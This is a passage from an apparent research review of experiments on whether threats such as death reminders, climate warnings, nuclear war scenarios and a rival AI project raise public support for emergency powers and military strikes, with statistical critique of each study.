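The writing task may not keep death on people's minds. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. After writing about death or dental pain, many of the students completed word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. For example, "COFF_ _" could become "coffee" or "coffin". The death group produced 0.17 more death-related words on average than the dental pain group. In a similar task, Landau and colleagues had reported increases of 0.55 to 0.82 words after flashing "WTC" or "911" on a screen too briefly for people to notice.

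So the writing task does bring death to mind, but only a little. The effect was strongest when students did the word task immediately, but according to the theory, people suppress thoughts of death at first, and these become more accessible after a delay. Rife and colleagues did not measure political attitudes. They suggest that the usual writing task may be too weak to make people defend their worldview, or that thinking about death may not have this effect at all.

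### What remains after correcting for publication bias

One large replication could fail because of an unlucky choice of experiment, so Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, analysed between 643 and 825 mortality-salience studies, depending on the method. An earlier meta-analysis had found a large average effect (*d* = 0.82). Chen and colleagues used several techniques to estimate what the average would be if unsuccessful studies had also been published.

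Publication bias inflates the results of small studies most, so one technique fits a line through the effects reported by small and large studies and extends it to an imaginary study so large that it has no sampling error. Here the line ended at about −0.11, a tiny effect opposite to the predicted direction. This method can underestimate the effect, especially when the true effect varies from study to study.

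A selection model instead estimates how many nonsignificant results are missing and gives more weight to the published ones. This model implied that about three quarters were missing and that the average effect was 0.36. It also implied that true effects in most of the studies ranged from −1.05 to 1.77, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any single experiment.

Two further techniques, p-curve and z-curve, are based on how far the significant results pass the threshold for significance. When studies are large enough to detect a real effect reliably, many results pass it by a wide margin, but most of these results did not. The techniques implied that only 19 to 25 percent of the significant studies would produce a significant result again if researchers repeated them exactly with new participants.

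Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the studies reflect real effects but that many individual findings may be spurious. They find some support for the theory in studies published after psychologists began reforming their methods in 2011, which looked somewhat stronger than earlier ones, and in Many Labs 4, where estimates were slightly higher at laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice. They recommend that future researchers assume an effect of about 0.36 and use 200 people per group, compared with a past average of about 28.

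Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who specialises in detecting publication bias, thinks even this is too generous. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), he points out that the z-curve analysis cannot rule out that every significant result was a false positive. His later post, Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, reports that many effects were inflated because *F*, a statistic researchers often publish, was entered in the data as a different statistic, *t*. For two groups, *F* is the square of *t*, so entering 9 instead of 3 triples the apparent effect. Using data without this mistake, Schimmack estimates an average effect of about 0.17, with little variation between studies.

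This criticism is strong because it explains why the techniques disagreed, and others can check it using the data Chen and colleagues shared. If the true effect size is 0.17, an experiment with 200 people per group would have about a 40 percent chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 540 per group for an 80 percent chance. None of the experiments on Bush, martyrdom or nuclear weapons came close to that size.

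An effect of 0.17 would still add about 7 percentage points to support for a measure that half the public already favoured. But it is an average over many kinds of outcome, and there is little reason to assume it applies to emergency powers or air strikes. Horschig's estimates are the most relevant and come from fairly large samples for this field, so they justify a bigger preregistered experiment. Until someone runs one, studies of this kind add very little to the evidence that existential threats make people accept extraordinary measures.

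### One's own death and a shared catastrophe

Even a reliable effect of thinking about death might not carry over to warnings about AI. Horschig, in *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, suggests that terrorism, climate change or a health emergency could arouse the same existential fear, and that leaders could exploit it by exaggerating threats. But a real emergency also changes what people believe about the danger and what might prevent it. A person who writes about her death learns nothing new, and no policy can stop her from dying eventually, so if she becomes more supportive of a nuclear strike, it is not because she has concluded that the strike is more necessary. Someone who hears that a foreign AI project may kill everyone within weeks has a reason to want the government to act, whether or not she thinks about her own death.

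The difference is greatest when the threat is to all of humanity. According to the theory, people cope with death by feeling part of a nation, faith or culture that will survive them. Human extinction would destroy all of these, so defending one's country would offer much less comfort. A threat to one country fits the theory better, because people's worldview can survive if their country wins. Experiments on national enemies may therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond to an AI that endangers every country at once. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write about their own death, the end of their country or the extinction of humanity, then asking all of them about the same emergency powers.

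## Experiments that vary how frightening a threat sounds

A warning gives people information about a danger, which writing about death does not. Researchers can test the effect of alarming language by describing the same danger to different people in milder or more frightening terms. Frightening messages can change what people do about their own health. In experiments on climate change, they have had much less effect on support for ordinary policies, though a few have made people more willing to let leaders bypass normal procedures.

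### Warnings about personal health

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger in order to change attitudes or behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Fear appeals moved people towards the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour by an average of *d* = 0.29. If half of a comparison group followed the advice, an effect of that size would mean about 61 percent of the people who saw the fear appeal followed it.

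Messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement (that the advice works or that the reader can follow it), as the extended parallel process model predicts. But messages without one still worked on average, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This is evidence against the model's prediction that a frightening message without a remedy drives people into denial.

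The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because readers of a health message may already know the remedy it leaves out. A smoker who reads about lung cancer knows that he could stop smoking, but a citizen who reads that a foreign AI project may kill everyone has no such obvious remedy.

Some psychologists have long suspected that too much fear makes people stop listening. To test this, Tannenbaum and colleagues used only studies with at least three levels of threat, since researchers may differ in what they call "moderate." They found no evidence that highly frightening messages were less effective than moderate ones, and only partial support for the idea that they were more effective. Messages in 89 of the 248 studies mentioned death, but these did not produce the differences that terror management theory predicts.

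Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, usually just to check that the message had been frightening. The average therefore measures the effect of frightening messages, and it is unclear how much of that effect came from fear rather than a calmer judgement that the danger was serious. The average may also be somewhat too high, because only 9 percent of the articles were unpublished. However, the samples averaged about 110 people, and studies that small would probably show a higher average than 0.29 if researchers had published only their significant results.

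*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a later synthesis of 30 meta-analyses, found that choices such as whether to stress gains or losses and whether to describe the remedy as highly effective have little effect on how persuasive a message is. This is compatible with the earlier result, because warning people may help even if one competent wording does about as well as another.

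Warnings also tend to change what people say more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals had larger effects on attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. In the only study that measured behaviour, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

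Most of this research concerns personal health, where the person who follows the advice benefits from it and bears most of the burden. A supporter of extraordinary measures may expect the burden to fall on someone else, such as a suspect held without charge, and her support hardly affects whether the government acts. An effective health warning is therefore only modest evidence that a similar warning would increase public support for emergency powers.

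### Climate forecasts and ordinary policies

Climate change is a better comparison, because it is a global danger that individuals cannot stop alone. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, tested whether people in Spain would support more climate policy if scientists' forecasts were worse. In April 2024 they showed 3,019 people a graph of global temperature up to 2100. Each person saw one of six scenarios, chosen at random, in which warming reached between 1.5°C and 4°C. The text with the mildest scenario predicted 15 percent more extreme weather events, and the text with the worst predicted 200 percent more.

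Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, whether the state should fund policies such as subsidies for electric cars, energy-saving renovation of buildings and new renewable energy plants. They also rated whether they would accept higher taxes to pay for them. Support was about the same in every scenario. Willingness to pay taxes was slightly higher at both extremes than in the middle, but the differences were not statistically significant.

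About 330 people rated each policy under each scenario, which gives a comparison of two scenarios an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.22. The study could have missed smaller effects, but the step from 1.5°C to 4°C is so large that one might have expected more than a small effect.

In May and June 2025 the researchers surveyed another 3,997 people. Everyone saw a forecast of 2.5°C, and some also read that torrential rain, floods, wildfires, heatwaves or droughts would become more likely. Most of these warnings had no significant effect on support for renewable energy plants or for taxes to fund them. The wildfire and drought warnings did have significant effects, but in inconsistent directions. There were ten comparisons, covering five kinds of event and two outcomes, so one or two significant results may be due to chance.

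These experiments show that making a forecast worse had little effect. Everyone in both surveys saw a graph of rising temperatures, so the experiments did not test whether seeing any forecast affects support for climate policy. People who saw the 1.5°C forecast might have supported climate policy less if they had seen no graph.

The results seem to conflict with the idea that the public weighs expected harms. People who weigh them should pay more to avoid four degrees of warming than to avoid one and a half, if the policy would be equally useful in both cases. But the researchers did not tell respondents how much a policy would reduce warming. Some may have thought that a few more solar plants could do nothing about four degrees, in which case the worse forecast would have made them doubt the policy as well as fear the warming more.

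*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A control group saw no climate message and read a passage of literature instead, while each of the other participants went through one of 11 exercises and messages proposed by behavioural scientists. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate fact on social media, and effort on a tedious task. In the task, participants searched pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed, up to eight trees.

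The gloomy message increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1 percent, more than any other message did, and the increase appeared even among people who doubted climate change. But the same message seemed to reduce the number of trees people earned, and it lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. Policy support rose most, though by only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future about what they were doing for the climate.

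People may have planted fewer trees after some messages because they ran out of patience, so the result does not establish that messages of doom make people talk more and do less. The messages that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, and the number task came last. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, some messages still appeared to reduce planting. The researchers also considered whether sharing a post might make people feel that they had already done their part. This seems unlikely, since people who were willing to share planted more trees than people who were not, whichever message they had seen.

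Behavioural scientists found these results hard to predict. In a linked forecasting study, academics predicted the effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than members of the public did. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, even compared with simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. People who design warnings by intuition, including experts, may therefore misjudge some of their effects.

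### A threat that seems more urgent

Frightening language can change how people see a problem without changing what they want done. In *Securitization through the schoolbook?*, Ide, Detges and Leimeister (2019) gave 359 German pupils aged 14 to 19 two texts each, modelled on school textbooks. Everyone read the same account of the causes of climate change. Half the texts then continued with everyday tips, such as switching off the light when leaving a room. The alarmist version called climate change a security risk, predicted mass migration and violent conflict, and presented the war in Darfur as an early example.

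Pupils who read the alarmist version were 16 percent more likely to call action on climate change "very urgent", with a margin of error from 5 to 26 percent. They were not clearly more likely to call climate change an important or immediate problem. They showed only weak signs of being more willing to change their lifestyle or accept stricter climate laws, and they were no more supportive of Germany interfering in countries that would not or could not protect the climate.

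The researchers also tested whether the alarmist text raised support indirectly, by increasing pupils' sense of urgency. Pupils who saw more urgency were more supportive of personal limits and stricter laws. The estimates suggested such an indirect effect, but the researchers called for caution because the sample was small. The estimates are also uncertain because the calculation assumes that the two texts affected support only through urgency. The comparison text was full of advice on changing one's lifestyle, which may have raised that group's willingness to act and hidden part of the alarmist text's effect.

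Support for foreign interference, the outcome closest to an extraordinary measure, did not change even in the indirect analysis. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for the fear, held by some critics of securitisation, that talk of climate security will license rich countries to intervene in poor ones. However, the sample was small and limited to teenagers in one region, and the question covered interference in general, without mentioning force.

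### Climate threat and decisions without parliament

The results look different when researchers ask who should decide. At the 2025 conference of the European Political Science Association, Lisanne de Blok and Hannah Werner presented *Who should govern on climate?*, an experiment with 6,000 people in the Netherlands and Italy. They showed participants projections of coastal flooding from rising seas, along with options for having elected representatives, experts, or the executive make climate policy.

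The flood threat raised support for decisions by the executive but not for decisions by experts. Expert rule may have had less room to gain support, because people in both countries already liked it a great deal, including those who opposed ambitious climate policy. Respondents understood that rule by experts or by the executive was less democratic, but they still considered decisions by experts, in particular, fairer and more acceptable.

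Lowande and Rogowski's study of executive orders in the pandemic had no comparison group outside the crisis. De Blok and Werner's experiment provides a comparison by varying the threat, and they found that a threat shifted opinion towards the executive. Their summary does not give the size of the effect, so it could be trivial or seriously worrying. Preferring quick decisions by ministers is also less extreme than wanting to suspend parliament.

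*Becoming authoritarian for the greater good?* (2022) describes an experiment with 1,480 Germans and 1,511 Spaniards in the winter of 2020–21. Respondents rated four authoritarian statements on a seven-point scale. Two were about obedience, including one that people should be grateful for leaders who tell them exactly what to do, and two were about punishing or shunning people who do not conform. One group read general versions of the statements, and the others read versions about the coronavirus or climate change. The values of *d* in the table were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

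| Version of the statements | Average in Germany | Average in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis mentioned | 4.42 | 4.46 |
| Climate change | 4.57 (*d* = 0.11, not significant) | 4.89 (*d* = 0.33) |
| COVID-19 | 5.18 (*d* = 0.52) | 5.03 (*d* = 0.42) |

Some of these effects are large for this field, but the wording changed who was being judged as well as the threat. The general group judged whether people who break "social rules" deserve severe punishment, while the climate group judged whether polluters do. A person can want polluters punished without being authoritarian, since polluting is often a crime. Similarly, "troublemakers and dissenters" were replaced with climate deniers and people who spread conspiracy theories, whom many respondents presumably already disliked.

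The objection applies less to the statements about obedience, which were changed only to mention the crisis, yet responses to these changed most. A change of target therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. In December 2020, though, people probably took "restraint and obedience" during the pandemic to mean wearing a mask and staying at home. Agreeing that this mattered is much milder than wanting an authoritarian government.

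The increases came mainly from people who did not usually hold authoritarian attitudes. The author takes this to mean that they weigh freedom against the need for collective action and change their minds in a crisis. The way attitudes were measured may explain part of the pattern. The scale of general authoritarian attitudes included a statement almost identical to one that the general group had already rated, so that group's two sets of answers were bound to match closely. The match would be looser in the crisis groups, which by itself makes people with low scores seem to shift more than people with high scores.

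In Germany, the climate and COVID-19 versions raised agreement among people who trusted scientists but not among those who had little trust in them. In this case, the people most ready to accept tough measures were those who took the experts' warnings most seriously, which counts against the assumption that only credulous or uninformed people will accept a drastic response.

### Anger at the wrong people

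A threat can also increase authoritarian attitudes unrelated to it. *The effects of communicating climate change threat* (Spaiser, Dunn, Milner and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 570 people. Reading about the threat made people angrier, and angrier people were more willing to act against climate change. People with authoritarian leanings showed less anger and less willingness to act, but the threat increased their authoritarian attitudes.

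Spaiser and colleagues propose that these people redirect their anger. Most people who are angry about climate change blame politicians for failing to deal with it, but someone who respects authority may find that uncomfortable and turn on groups that do not conform. A follow-up, *Authoritarian Reactive Climate Anger Displacement Effect (ARCADE)*, found the same pattern in a YouGov survey of 1,967 people and showed that it could also lead people to obstruct climate action.

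The replication makes the pattern more believable, since 570 people is a small sample to divide by condition and by personality. The explanation is harder to confirm, because a person whose anger has moved to another target and a person who was never angry about the climate would both report little anger at politicians. A threat could also raise authoritarian attitudes by making people feel insecure, without redirecting their anger.

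This result does not necessarily contradict the German and Spanish experiment, in which people with authoritarian leanings were the ones who did not shift, because the two studies measured different outcomes. In Germany and Spain, the climate version gave people the chance to punish polluters and shun climate deniers, which may have little appeal for someone with traditional views. Spaiser and colleagues measured authoritarian attitudes that were not aimed at solving the climate problem. Taken together, the studies suggest that a warning can lead some people to support repression of those who make the danger worse, and others to support repression of those they already disliked.

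This result is odd under securitisation theory, in which people accept drastic measures in order to remove a threat. Becoming less tolerant of nonconformists in response to a flood forecast comes close to the definition of overreaction, because intolerance cannot stop a flood.

### Calling something a security problem

Climate campaigners sometimes hope that talking about security will win over people who do not care about the environment. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, tested this with 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Half read an introduction about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need to secure energy supplies. The others read about floods, droughts and the need to prevent climate change. Everyone then rated the same three proposals: more renewable energy, better energy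 efficiency and a minimum energy tax across the European Union.

Average support was 4.79 out of 7 with the security introduction and 4.76 with the climate one. The researchers had predicted higher support with the security introduction, but their sample was large enough to rule out an average advantage of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the choice between the two introductions made practically no difference overall.

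Lindahl and colleagues asked people which crisis of the past decade had most changed how they saw their future. The climate introduction raised support for the proposals among people who chose climate change and lowered it among people who chose immigration or the economy. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. A speaker who switches from one threat to another may therefore swap one group of supporters for another of similar size. Because both introductions described a crisis, the experiment cannot show whether either was better than a calm one.

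*How Does a Security Frame Affect Support for Refugee Protection* (Schnyder, 2021) tested the effect of a warning that governments could not always tell refugees from terrorists. Participants in France and Germany, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2019, read either a paragraph containing the warning or nothing. The warning had no significant effect on how important people considered refugee protection, how they ranked it against other world problems, or how many refugees they wanted to admit. Among those who read the warning, 77 percent wanted to admit the same number of refugees or more, compared with 67 percent of those who did not read it.

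With 85 participants, this experiment could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.6 or larger, more than twice the average for fear appeals, so its result is very weak evidence either way. Schnyder acknowledges that the result does not prove the frame has no effect. She suggests that four years of living alongside refugees may have made people harder to alarm, but the experiment did not compare people with more and less contact.

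The International Social Survey Programme provides a much larger comparison. It asked people in 29 countries whether the government should have the right to monitor emails and other information on the internet. A later question mentioned measures taken "in the name of national security" and asked whether the government should have the right to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge. Of about 22,000 people, 33 percent were more favourable when the question mentioned security, 20 percent were less favourable, and 47 percent gave the same answer to both.

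The difference was greatest in liberal democracies such as Sweden and Norway. In Hungary, India and Turkey, average support was lower for the version that mentioned security. People under less liberal governments may have learned to distrust officials who invoke national security, or may take the phrase to mean protecting the regime from its own citizens. Surprisingly, people who had voted for the governing party were no more responsive to the security wording than other people were.

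This was a comparison of two questions, not an experiment. Everyone answered both in the same order, and the questions described different kinds of surveillance, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the word "security". The contrast between countries is more informative because people in every country answered the same pair of questions. It suggests that a government's past conduct affects how people respond to its warnings.

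### Who gives the warning

Party loyalty is another reason to believe or dismiss a warning. Bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, expected people to give up more liberties when the warning came from their own side. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read a warning that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, and that China was spying on Americans and could attack the electric grid. They were told it came from one of three sources: a non-partisan, a Democratic-leaning or a Republican-leaning think tank. They then answered six questions about measures such as banning social media platforms, inspecting online content and letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security.

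Overall, the think tank's politics made no significant difference to any answer. But among Republicans, support for banning social media platforms was about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale when the think tank leaned Democratic than when it was non-partisan, roughly as expected if people discount the other side's warnings.

The result for the Supreme Court question went the other way. Republicans who read a warning from a Republican-leaning think tank were about 0.3 points less willing to let the president ignore the court than Republicans who read one from a non-partisan think tank. The president at the time was Joe Biden, a Democrat. Bin Oslan suggests, after seeing the results, that any mention of party reminded people who would be using the power. This is plausible and fits the view that people judge an emergency power partly by who holds it. But only three of the twelve comparisons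 between Republicans and Democrats were significant, so the explanation needs to be tested separately.

Every respondent in this experiment read the same alarming claims about China, so the results can't show whether those claims made people more willing to give up liberties. Think tanks are also weak messengers, and a president or party leader might have had more influence in either direction.

### Why worse news often changes so little

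High initial support partly explains the weak climate results. In the 63-country experiment, people averaged 85.7 out of 100 on belief in climate change and 72.2 on policy support, which left less room for a message to raise either. Several messages had their greatest effect on belief among people who had been unsure, which fits this ceiling effect. But the ceiling effect cannot explain the Spanish results on taxes, where many answers fell near the middle of the scale and worse forecasts still did not raise support.

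Rodon and colleagues point to the date of their forecasts, 2100. Most of today's adults will have died by then, and a global average temperature is hard to picture. One exercise in the 63-country experiment tried to make climate change feel closer in time and place. Of the eleven exercises tested, it strengthened belief the most, but only by 2.3 points. Distance therefore seems to be part of the problem, though probably a small part. These experiments did not test anything close to a warning with a deadline of weeks.

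Prior exposure may matter more. Spaniards have heard climate forecasts for years, and only 2 percent of those surveyed denied that the climate was changing, so one more graph gives them little reason to change their minds. The health information that Alsan and colleagues presented early in the pandemic was new to many people, which may be why it had more effect. If novelty explains the difference, a warning about an unfamiliar danger should have more effect than one about climate change, and the effect should shrink as the warning becomes familiar. The same reasoning applies to AI, about which opinions may be less settled.

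The outcome researchers measure also makes a large difference. People who have argued about energy taxes for a decade know what they think of them, but they have probably spent less time considering whether ministers should be able to act without parliament, so a flood map may change their minds more easily on that question. This would explain why de Blok and Werner found an effect where Rodon and colleagues did not, but so would differences in the countries, the maps or the comparison groups. Researchers could find out by showing a flood map to some people in one country and not to others, then asking all of them about both a climate tax and government by decree.

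## Experiments on striking first

The experiments on flood maps and terrorism warnings mostly tested support for taxes, surveillance and rule by decree. Researchers have also asked ordinary people whether they would kill large numbers of foreigners. Apart from Horschig's work on reminders of death, the main evidence comes from experiments in which people imagine a war with Iran and decide whether to use a nuclear weapon first. A few dozen people have also answered a question about attacking China to stop an AI project.

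### A nuclear strike to end a war

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino modelled the scenario on President Truman's choice in 1945 between bombing Japanese cities and invading Japan. In it, Iran attacks the United States, which invades and gets stuck in a ground war. The president can fight on and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A substantial share of Americans chose the bomb, even though the United States would win either way.

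In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers in a war scenario to see what people were responding to. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The sample was split about evenly between men and women and between Democrats and Republicans. Everyone read a mock news article in which Iranian jets sink an aircraft carrier and kill 2,403 sailors. Three months into the invasion of Iran, the head of the armed forces offers the president a "shock strategy" of dropping a single large nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second largest city. The article does not recommend for or against the strike.

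The expected number of American deaths in the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000. One version gave no number and instead mentioned political tension and public opposition to the war. The nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians and, in most versions, prevent any further American deaths. Between 398 and 484 people read about each level of American losses, and about half of them saw each civilian death toll. The table gives the share who preferred the nuclear strike, calculated from the counts in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*.

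| Expected American deaths if the ground war continues | Strike kills 100,000 civilians | Strike kills two million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each percentage is based on about 200 people, so the margin of error is up to 7 points either way. The percentages rise far too much from the top of each column to the bottom for the increase to be chance. The columns differ by no more than the margin of error until American losses reach 20,000, so killing twenty times as many civilians made little or no difference in the smaller wars.

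About a fifth of respondents would have killed 100,000 people to save 100 soldiers, and about as many would have killed two million. Someone who counts all lives equally would reject the bomb in every version. Some respondents said they were looking for an acceptable ratio of Iranian to American deaths, but a fixed ratio doesn't fit the results well either. Support was 25.5 percent when the strike killed 100,000 civilians to save 1,000 soldiers and 35.9 percent when it killed two million to save 20,000, though both strikes kill 100 civilians for each soldier saved. The number of Americans at risk seems to have mattered more than the ratio.

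Another version tested whether people care about how many soldiers a strike saves or about reducing losses to zero. A strike that reduced American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 won less support than one that reduced them from 8,000 to none, although both saved 8,000 lives. This resembles Sunstein's point that people put a high value on removing the last part of a risk. But people could also reasonably think less of the first strike because 12,000 further deaths mean it did not end the fighting.

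The version with no death toll is harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it about a month later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. It also described a different consequence of continuing the war. Still, support fell to about one in seven, which suggests that most of the people who chose the bomb did so to protect soldiers.

The survey's scenario does not pose an existential threat, because the United States will win the war and neither the state nor its way of life is in danger. Iran has attacked first, so the bomb would be a first use of nuclear weapons but not a preventive strike. The results show that many people will support extreme violence when much less than national survival is at stake, but they can't show how much more support a threat to survival would produce. The survey predates the real conflict between the United States and Iran in 2026,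 which may have changed opinions in either direction.

### How a worse option changes the choice

Later in the survey, all participants learned that the military had a revised plan with two possible targets. They could now choose to continue the ground war, launch a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, or launch one that would kill two million. Slovic and colleagues expected the deadlier strike to make the other strike look better.

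Among people who had first considered the 100,000-death strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon barely rose, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Some people switched from the ground war to the bomb, but others switched the opposite way, including one who decided that soldiers "know what they've signed up for" and civilians do not.

Among people who had first considered the two-million-death strike, total support rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent, while support for the deadlier strike fell to 5.1 percent. Of the people who had rejected killing two million, 169 agreed to kill 100,000. One called it "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues treat this as evidence that comparison can make an atrocity feel acceptable. But part of the increase can be explained without bias, because a person can consistently think that saving the troops justifies killing 100,000 people but not two million.

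Comparing the groups at the end gives better evidence. By then both had the same three options and the same information, and differed only in which strike they had been randomly assigned to consider first. If their preferences had been stable, about equal shares would have chosen a nuclear weapon. Instead, 40.0 percent of those who started with the worse plan chose one, compared with 32.2 percent of the others. With almost 1,500 people in each group, that gap is too large to be chance, so seeing the worse plan first added about 8 percentage points of support. An official who wants a strike could exploit this by presenting an appalling plan first and a smaller one afterwards.

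Respondents who considered it important that 100,000 deaths are "somehow better" than two million were on average 46 points more likely to choose the smaller strike. That figure deserves less weight because people rated the importance of this thought after choosing, when those who had just agreed to bomb a city had a motive to emphasise that it could have been worse.

### Punitive attitudes, party and gender

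Slovic and colleagues also counted how many of eight punitive attitudes each person held. The items included support for the death penalty, belief in Hell, agreement that some people deserve to suffer, and support for closing the southern border to illegal immigration. Among people who held none or one of these attitudes, 10.5 percent preferred the 100,000-death strike, compared with 47.2 percent of those who held five or more. Even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than 40 percent of the highly punitive group chose to bomb.

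Punitive attitudes had much less effect when the article gave no number of American deaths. Support in the highly punitive group was then below 20 percent, although this version also described Iran sinking the ship and killing the sailors. Wanting to punish Iran was evidently not enough to win most of this group's support when there were no soldiers to save.

Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose the bomb, but the gap shrank among people with similar scores. The table shows support for the strike that would kill 100,000 people.

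| Punitive attitudes held | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9.9% | 23.1% (only 13 people) |
| 2 to 4 | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| 5 to 8 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Everyone | 20.6% | 43.5% |

The researchers go too far in concluding from this that the difference between the parties is more psychological than political. The eight items in their index also cover gun rights, abortion and Confederate monuments, on which the parties disagree. Only 2.2 percent of Republicans scored low, compared with 57.5 percent of Democrats, so matching people on this index comes close to matching them on party. A shorter index limited to punishment would be a fairer test.

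Women were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever the article gave a number of American deaths. Across all the main versions, 35.5 percent of women and 28.3 percent of men preferred the 100,000-death strike, though women who chose it were more likely to say that their preference was slight. When the article left the number out, men were more willing than women. The researchers had predicted this and take it as a sign that women were more concerned to protect the troops. But the reversal is weak evidence, because it amounts to 2 percentage points for the smaller strike and 5 for the larger, with only about 100 men and 100 women in each comparison.

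### A strike on a Chinese AI project

People will sometimes accept weapons they would otherwise oppose if a rival has them. In a Gallup survey, 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI, and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first. Supporting the development of a weapon is very different from supporting its use, and only very small studies have asked about an attack over AI.

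The earliest experiment was a pilot with 42 people from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where many users worry about AI risk. About half, chosen at random, imagined being president of the United States. In the scenario, advisers tell the president that a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, and that within days or weeks China intends to give it control of the country's systems, including its military. China seems to be deliberately hiding this. The national security team calls the situation a plausible existential threat to national security and unanimously recommends an immediate strike "using all available capabilities".

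In the pilot, 38 percent authorised the strike, which is eight people if 21 read the scenario. The 95 percent interval would then run from 21 to 59 percent, so the result is compatible with support from about a fifth of such people or from a clear majority.

All 42 participants also estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. People who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four. For example, they put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the other group, and the chance of mutual inspections at 28 percent, compared with 23. A combined test gave a *p*-value of 0.040, so a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 25 such studies if the scenario had no effect. This is borderline evidence that the scenario changed what people *expected*. Someone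 might think a frightening crisis would force the two countries to negotiate without being any more in favor of a treaty.

*Mikko's Shortform* describes a follow-up with 40 people in the United States that this time measured support for cooperation directly. The crisis scenario did not significantly change that support. There was little room for an increase, because people in this study and a companion study averaged above 6 on a seven-point scale for the statement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI.

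Ninety percent of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20 percent of liberals. If only half of the participants read the scenario, as in the pilot, these percentages could represent just nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals. The confidence intervals would then be about 60 to 98 percent for conservatives and 6 to 51 percent for liberals. They don't overlap, so some ideological gap probably exists, but it could be much smaller than 70 points. In the larger Iran study, the gap between the parties was about 23 points.

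Conservatives and liberals nevertheless did not differ significantly in their attitudes to cooperation. Evidently a person can want a joint international AI project and still be willing to bomb China if it seems about to win the race alone. Strong support for a treaty in a poll therefore doesn't show that the public would oppose a strike.

The scenario also makes the strike easy to approve. The advisers are unanimous, no better intelligence is coming, and the only alternative is to do nothing. Participants could not choose an ultimatum, a cyberattack or a call to Beijing. The text does not state the strike's chance of success or mention that China has nuclear weapons, and "all available capabilities" could include American capabilities. Mentioning retaliation seemed to make a difference in Horschig's American experiment, so omitting it could matter here too.

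More importantly for the question of existential threat, no respondents read about a milder version of the same crisis, so the 38 percent might have been just as high if the advisers had described an ordinary military advance. The scenario also describes a threat to the American state. A respondent who thought a self-improving AI would kill everyone, including people in China, might have asked why the president couldn't warn China's leaders.

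Nobody appears to have published a larger experiment on attacking a country over AI. A useful one would vary the severity of the threat, the chance that the strike would work, and the alternatives on offer. It would need about 380 people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 38 to 48 percent. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that the research organisation RAND ran for another purpose, in which participants diagnose an AI crisis together, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. This format is more realistic than a yes-or-no question, and it lets participants question the intelligence and suggest other responses.

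### Why a state might attack over AI

The vignette is artificial, but strategists take the possibility behind it seriously. They usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks. A preventive strike would aim to stop a rival from getting AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow, while the rival is still weak enough to attack.

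In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why America's adversaries might be tempted to strike first. Powerful AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way on everything indefinitely. It could then threaten the survival of other states. American leaders might promise not to, but an aggressive government would make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Even a sincere government could change its mind or lose office. A rival that cannot rely on the promise may prefer to fight now, and may even consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking.

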